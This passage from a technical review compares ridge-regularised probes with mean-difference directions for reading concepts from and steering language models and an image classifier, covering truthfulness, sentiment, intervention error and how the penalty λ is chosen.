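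The sentiment results depended on a mismatch between the probe's training texts and the steering prompts. Sadeghi and Becker trained the probe on the first 120 words of each review but steered on the shortened review with the added phrase. When they trained the probe on the steering prompts instead, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22 to 54 per cent as strongly as Δμ. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

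For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt and changing the separator between question and answer. In Gemma, the direction at λ = τ then steered better than Δμ, mainly because the effect of Δμ had dropped by two thirds. The best λ was still smaller for reading than for steering in all six combinations, but how much worse a probe steers than Δμ clearly depends on the prompts.

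The difference between reading and steering also held across layers. With a coarser set of λ values, Sadeghi and Becker found the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ did not steer at all. At later layers, a concept could be easy to read but hard to steer. At layer 28 of LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.94, but the effect of steering with Δμ was only 0.011, down from 0.333 at layer 14.

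They also steered the models toward a third concept, answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that a model answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with Δμ raised the share of these replies by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe's weights raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so for this concept the weights worked about as well as Δμ in Qwen and Gemma.

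### Does only the part along Δμ steer?

If the part of w_λ perpendicular to Δμ has no effect on behaviour, the steering effect of w_λ depends only on its cosine with Δμ and the size of the push. Sadeghi and Becker therefore predicted the effect by multiplying the cosine by the strength of the push relative to that for Δμ. Near the probe end of the family, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and pushes could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for Δμ with the same side effect. Each cell of the table gives the prediction and then the measurement, both as multiples of the effect of Δμ.

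| Concept and λ | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, τ | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.64 |
| Truthfulness, 10τ | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.53, 1.07 |
| Sentiment, τ | 0.59, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.79 | 0.57, 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 10τ | 0.93, 1.21 | 1.03, 1.42 | 0.83, 1.27 |

The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the whole family, but this is a weak test because both curves start low at the probe end and rise toward Δμ. The individual values are more informative. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the prediction was almost exact at 10τ and too high at τ, so there is no sign that the perpendicular part helped. For sentiment, every direction in the table steered better than predicted, so the perpendicular part apparently steered too. That could happen if some later components give the suppressors weights similar to the probe's.

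In Gemma, the predictions were too low for both concepts. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large part of Gemma's Δμ that helps with neither reading nor steering and lowers the cosine of Δμ with every other direction. Gemma's Δμ still steered the model, although its AUROC was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

Chance may explain some of this, because it also affects the mean difference, mostly along high-variance directions. With n examples in two equal classes, the typical error in Δμ along a component is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The corresponding error in Fisher's weights is 2/(σ√n), which is largest where σ is small. A moderate λ limits both errors, so an intermediate direction could steer better than Δμ simply because it is a less noisy estimate.

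The higher AUROC near λ = τ shows that the covariance adjustment removes real noise from the score, since a probe fitted to chance patterns would not improve on new data. But the improvement may not come from suppressor dimensions, because the probe could also gain by giving less weight to noisy dimensions. Setting the off-diagonal covariances in Σ_W to zero would separate the two explanations.

The experiment also does not test full cancellation, because it used fewer examples than dimensions. As λ approaches zero, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ orthogonal to every direction in which training examples of the same class differ. That vector gives all training examples of a class the same score, but it is not Fisher's discriminant.

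### Probes that predict well but do not steer

Emneby and colleagues report a sharper contrast for unpenalised regression probes. Besides the birth-year task, they used a small transformer, with 64-dimensional activations, that another group had trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The probabilities of these states, given the symbols so far, determine the best prediction of the next symbol. They used a probe to read the three probabilities from the activation, then changed the activation to represent other probabilities and checked whether the network's predictions changed correctly.

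The reference method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from the results of interventions, as in Dalton's experiment. Decoding error is the mean squared difference between each direction's predictions and the target. Intervention error is the mean squared difference between the output after the intervention and the intended output.

| Model | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
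|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

For Llama, 13.7 is also the error without any intervention, so the unpenalised probe's direction had essentially no effect. The ridge probe roughly halved the error. It was fitted without any intervention results, yet its direction was within about 26 degrees of the DAS direction, which is very close in 4,096 dimensions. It also put little weight on the component with the most variance (25,570), so it was not simply following variance. Increasing λ further made interventions with the Llama probe worse again, much as steering in the previous experiment often worked best with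 a direction somewhat short of Δμ.

The contrast comes partly from the size of the interventions. In Llama, Emneby and colleagues replace the coordinate along the direction with another person's. The two coordinates typically differ by √2 times the standard deviation along that direction, so the step is about 0.2 for the unpenalised probe, 2.8 for the ridge probe and 4.1 for DAS. In the toy model, they make the smallest change that brings the probe's output to the target. This change is also tiny when the probe has large weights on low-variance directions.

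Steps of a natural size suit the question of whether the network normally uses a direction, because when activations hardly vary along it, later layers could use it only by amplifying it greatly. But a steering vector can be added at any strength, and the experiment does not show what a push as long as the ridge probe's would do. The same limit applies to a further test, which ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe and found no direction that affected the output.

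In the toy result, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5 per cent of the squared length of the unpenalised probe's weights. Activations along it vary by about a billionth of a unit, which may be little more than rounding error. Emneby and colleagues fitted this probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error cannot explain the large weight. Dividing a tiny covariance by an even tinier variance is enough to produce it. This component is probably not a typical suppressor.

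The toy model shows that a probe can predict well on new data even if the network does not use the probe's direction. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but the unpenalised probe's direction had no effect on the output. Its error stayed low on new data because its weights had picked up real regularities in the activations.

### Penalising reliance instead of steering

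Fel and colleagues at Goodfire compared similar directions in an image classifier without steering it. They used a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every training image shows either a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on a land background. A classifier can learn to label these images correctly using only the background. To prevent this, they estimated a direction for the background from separate, balanced images and penalised the classifier for relying on it. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

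To move between a probe and the mean difference, they chose the direction v that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the background label and the activation's coordinate along v, and V is the variance of that coordinate. At γ = 0 only the correlation matters, which gives Fisher's discriminant. At γ = 1 the product is proportional to (v·Δμ)², so the best direction is Δμ. As γ grows further, v turns toward the direction of greatest variance, whether or not it has anything to do with the background. Between 0 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge family again, with λ = γV(v)/(1 − γ).

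With the image network's weights frozen, the Fisher direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one. A logistic probe's direction gave about 80 per cent and the mean difference about 90 per cent. Accuracy stayed near its highest level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, then fell.

This fits the earlier result that a linear output can be independent of a concept only if its weights are perpendicular to the mean difference. The experiment shows which direction is useful for restricting a classifier during training, but not what adding that direction to the activations would do.

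The comparison also has a version of the step-size problem, because the penalty multiplies the classifier's sensitivity along v by the activation's coordinate along v. At the same strength, the penalty is therefore weaker for a low-variance direction. The balanced validation set had only 512 images for 384 dimensions, so the Fisher direction probably contained a large estimation error.

### Choosing λ

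Gao and colleagues choose λ by accuracy on held-out examples, separately for each model, layer and concept. Across six models and six datasets, their probes were on average 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference at the best layer, and 7.2 points averaged over all layers. Logistic probes with a fixed penalty were less than one point better than the mean difference at the best layer. Tuning λ therefore matters a lot for reading concepts, and it removes many weights that arose by chance, because those weights lower accuracy on new data.

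Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ when the probe will be used for steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, choosing λ by accuracy would have given a value near τ, where truthfulness probes usually steered badly. Held-out accuracy also gives no reason to remove weights that cancel real noise, because those weights improve it.

Gao and colleagues standardise the activations and then convert the probe's weights back to the original scale. Under a very heavy penalty, the final weight on dimension j is therefore proportional to Δμ_j/s_j², where s_j is the dimension's standard deviation. No value of λ turns such a probe into the mean difference unless the standard deviations are equal.

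Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of λ values and keeping the one with the best intervention result. This requires running the network for every candidate and knowing what output a successful intervention should produce. They selected λ and reported results on the same data, which slightly favours the ridge probe, though choosing among only about a dozen values limits the bias. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this bias by selecting λ on one set of test examples and measuring its effect on another.

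A penalty that works well in one model may be useless in another, even as a multiple of τ. In Llama-2-7B, the component with a variance of 25,570 alone raises τ, the average variance per dimension, to at least 6.2. The best penalty for that model, λ/n = 1.25, was therefore at most 0.2τ, while the best penalties in the other three models ranged from 10τ to 316τ. The best penalty also varied between layers of the same model. For truthfulness in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker selected 100τ at layers 8 to 16, but 10τ at layers 18 to 28.
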